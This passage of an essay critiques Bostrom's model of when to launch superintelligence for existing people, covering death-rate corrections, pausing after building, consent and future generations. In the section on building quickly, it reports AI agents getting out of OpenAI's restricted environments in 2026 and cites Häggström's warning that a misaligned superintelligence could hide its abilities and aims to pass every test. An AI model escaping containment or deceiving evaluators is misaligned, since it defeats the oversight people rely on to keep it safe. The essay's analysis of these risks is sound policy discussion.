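A more basic problem is that the model exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. To get an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everybody a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that means about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure for daily deaths. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably die several decades from now. The model spreads their deaths evenly over time, so a short delay seems to cause more deaths than it would.

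The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year. With that rate in the plain model, people who face a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait until it reaches about 6%, rather than 19%. This takes about 11 years instead of 8 months, or about 10 years after accounting for the aging of today's population. If the risk is only 5%, they should still launch at once.

The correction makes less difference if life after the launch would be much better, because waiting then postpones the improvement for everyone, in addition to the deaths that occur during the wait. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the correction lengthens the best delay from zero to about 2.4 years for a 20% risk, and from 6.7 years to about 11 for a 50% risk. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends on how long people live on average, not on when they die.

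### Building quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers could then study that system under controlled conditions, instead of only weaker ones, and use its abilities to help with the research. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and very slow progress after that.

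On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for a few months or years between building the system and releasing it widely. It is often also best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would, since the rapid progress cannot start until it exists. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also models a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The probability that it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to the risk that remains. A single test hardly distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because the system would pass 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, but a system with a 95% risk will usually fail. The best policy is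 to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance. As with the undammed valley, the option value of waiting depends on people being willing to act on what they learn.

The argument for speed depends on the period of rapid progress, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no measurements. It also assumes that researchers can keep a superintelligent system under control while they study it, yet much less capable AI agents got out of OpenAI's restricted environments in 2026. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its intelligence and its aims. Such a system could pass every test however dangerous it was, so its results would be falsely reassuring.

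The pause would also have to come when a company has the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over this pause than over how long the system takes to build. That may be true if one company is well ahead, but he accepts that none clearly is at present.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. A pause might come too early, never end, or create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. He also worries that a ban with an exemption for national security would push AI research into the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Research might also move to countries that cooperate less. If calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing warnings about AI.

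Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could go on forever without anyone intending it. First, people often want to put off something unpleasant each time it is due, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water, and the people in charge could treat each launch date the same way. Second, those in charge might always be fairly young and healthy. They could reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference might have replaced them.

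Bostrom considers three kinds of pause. If a leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work, the pause ends when a rival catches up, so it carries little risk of becoming permanent. A government moratorium could last longer, but would involve bureaucracy and perhaps the military. An international ban could avoid some of those problems if it covered everyone and inspectors could check it, but it would be the hardest to end. He looks more favorably on limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China both stop large training runs for a fixed time.

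These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. But several of them describe pauses that fail, for instance because research continues in secret, and they count against a successful pause only to the extent that nobody can tell in advance whether a pause will succeed. Bostrom mentions that a campaign might also do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. He doesn't give a matching list of ways hurrying towards superintelligence could go wrong, so it is hard to tell whether these side effects favor going faster or slower overall. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

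### Most lives for a few long ones

The online post drew many objections, and Bostrom answered some of them. One reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the share of people who would die at launch, instead of the chance that everyone would. Since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40, the simple model would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would think monstrous.

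Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same.

The first reply is fair. The second relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which applies better to a government that fails to stop a launch than to a company that carries one out. The reader also pointed out that the mass killing is in one way less bad than the gamble, because its survivors could have descendants. Heart patients sometimes gamble with their lives, and neither consideration shows that people should never do so. But an average leaves out a great deal, and a higher life expectancy is not enough to make a gamble right.

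### Whose operation it is

A heart patient chooses whether to risk their own life in surgery, but with superintelligence a few people would make that choice for everyone. Häggström, a mathematical statistician who credits Bostrom with much of his own thinking about AI, complains that the paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of people on Earth should agree, though he doesn't demand unanimity. He also guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on this question.

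Another reader made a similar point about the surgery comparison, and Bostrom answered that working out the risks can help whoever makes the decision, even though it doesn't settle who that should be. He is right, and a patient would want the same information from a surgeon. But the people affected have different interests, and Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

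The difference can be so large that launching at a 19% risk would be a good gamble for one person and a terrible one for another. Suppose again that safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. Under the plain model's rule, somebody with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch as soon as the risk from superintelligence is below about 32%. A young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying each year should want to wait until the risk is below about 0.3%, or until they are older and have less time to wait.

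Bostrom notes that many theories of social policy give extra weight to people who are badly off, and that this would favor an earlier launch. The old and the sick are obviously badly off in that they will soon die. But it is less clear that their claim to treatment entitles them to expose healthy people to a risk of death. Quinn and Woollard wanted to protect people from being sacrificed in this way.

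### The benefits are assumed

All these calculations assume that a successful launch soon gives long lives to everyone alive at the time. Readers questioned whether a cure for aging would reach everybody, and whether the people who controlled a superintelligence would share its benefits. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would bring 1,400-year lives for all, and that otherwise people would live as long as they do now. In the simple model, the threshold for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, it falls to about 25%.

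Bostrom's model also assumes that death is the worst outcome. But a small group might use a superintelligence to enslave everyone else, or the system might keep people alive in terrible conditions. If such outcomes are at all likely, the model makes launching look better than it is. Bostrom writes that the acceptable risk of misalignment might be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody. That follows only if the survivors would have lives worth living, and he gives little reason to expect that they would.

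Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, since most people now alive could then expect to live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his results more than most of the factors he models in detail. When several readers asked about other ways of extending life, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, and added that such progress has so far been slow.

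### Children and the survival of humanity

Besides wanting long, good lives for themselves, people want their children to live well, and many want humanity to survive. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother who would like an early launch for her own sake may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier launch for her sake.

This argument doesn't cover people not yet born, or the wish that the world should not end. Bostrom replied to one reader that such wishes belong in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has set aside. Another reader thought it absurd to base public decisions on a view that ignores future people. Bostrom answered that governments mostly spend money on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. He is right about the spending, but a government that gives future people little weight may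 still give them some, and a politician who cared nothing about human extinction after everyone now alive had died would be very unusual.

Even a little concern for the future can justify a much longer delay. In the plain model, with a risk of extinction that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives existing people the highest life expectancy, about 910 years, with a 19% chance of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait almost 20 years, and the chance of extinction would fall to about 6%.

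Bostrom wrote in the discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it after considering everything. He thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. Häggström fears that readers will ignore this qualification. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" argument, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that the calculations imply this if only existing people count.

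The criticism is partly justified. The paper's title refers to "existing people" and Bostrom explains this restriction early, so careful readers will not miss it. But he also writes, without stating the restriction, that surgery is the appropriate comparison for superintelligence, and people who quote that sentence are unlikely to quote the restriction. When a reader raised the same worry, he agreed that it was plausible. Possible misuse doesn't make the calculation wrong, but it is a reason to state its limits clearly.

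### Astronomical waste

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom had considered delay from the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). On his website, he introduces the paper with the image of suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilization could use that energy to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives, so every year before it exists wastes energy that could have supported some of them.

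Bostrom nevertheless cites the 2003 paper for the conclusion that even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by about one percentage point would make up for it.

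On this view the lost time hardly matters, and the main drawback of waiting is that something else may destroy humanity first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it otherwise. The rule is useful but leaves out how quickly safety improves. If waiting doesn't make AI safer, it only exposes people to the other dangers for longer, however high the risk from AI is.

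The next table applies Bostrom's method to both views. The risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. On the impersonal view, the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, so the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h / (h + r), where h is the yearly risk of ruin from everything else and r is the yearly rate at which the risk from AI falls.

| What waiting costs | Launch when the risk from AI is | Delay |
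|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of existing people die each year, as in the plain model | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.76% of existing people die each year, as they do now | 6% | 11 years |
| Other dangers carry a 0.7% risk of ruin each year | 6% | 11 years |
| Other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of ruin each year | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Other dangers carry a 0.01% risk of ruin each year | 0.09% | 51 years |

The third row matches Alexander's estimate that without AI, humanity would have about a 50% chance of disaster within a century. The impersonal view then recommends about the same delay as the person-affecting view does with the actual death rate. The two views recommend substantially different delays only if the other dangers are much smaller than Alexander thinks. The last two rows also assume that safety research keeps removing a tenth of the risk each year for decades, whereas Bostrom expects it to slow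 down.

The impersonal view can also be taken too far. Häggström quotes Bostrom's older claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Taken literally, this could justify letting a great many people die for an improvement in safety too small to detect. Häggström was uneasy about politicians acting on that claim, and is now even more uneasy about them acting on the new paper.

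On both views, anyone who wants to wait has to explain what the extra time will achieve, since people will die and other dangers will continue in the meantime. Those who want to launch soon have to explain why another year of safety work would not be worth those losses. Bostrom's model helps clarify their disagreement, which is mainly about the present risk, how fast it would fall, and how much future generations matter. The model can't be used to determine when to launch, because nobody has measured the first two, and the third is a moral question.
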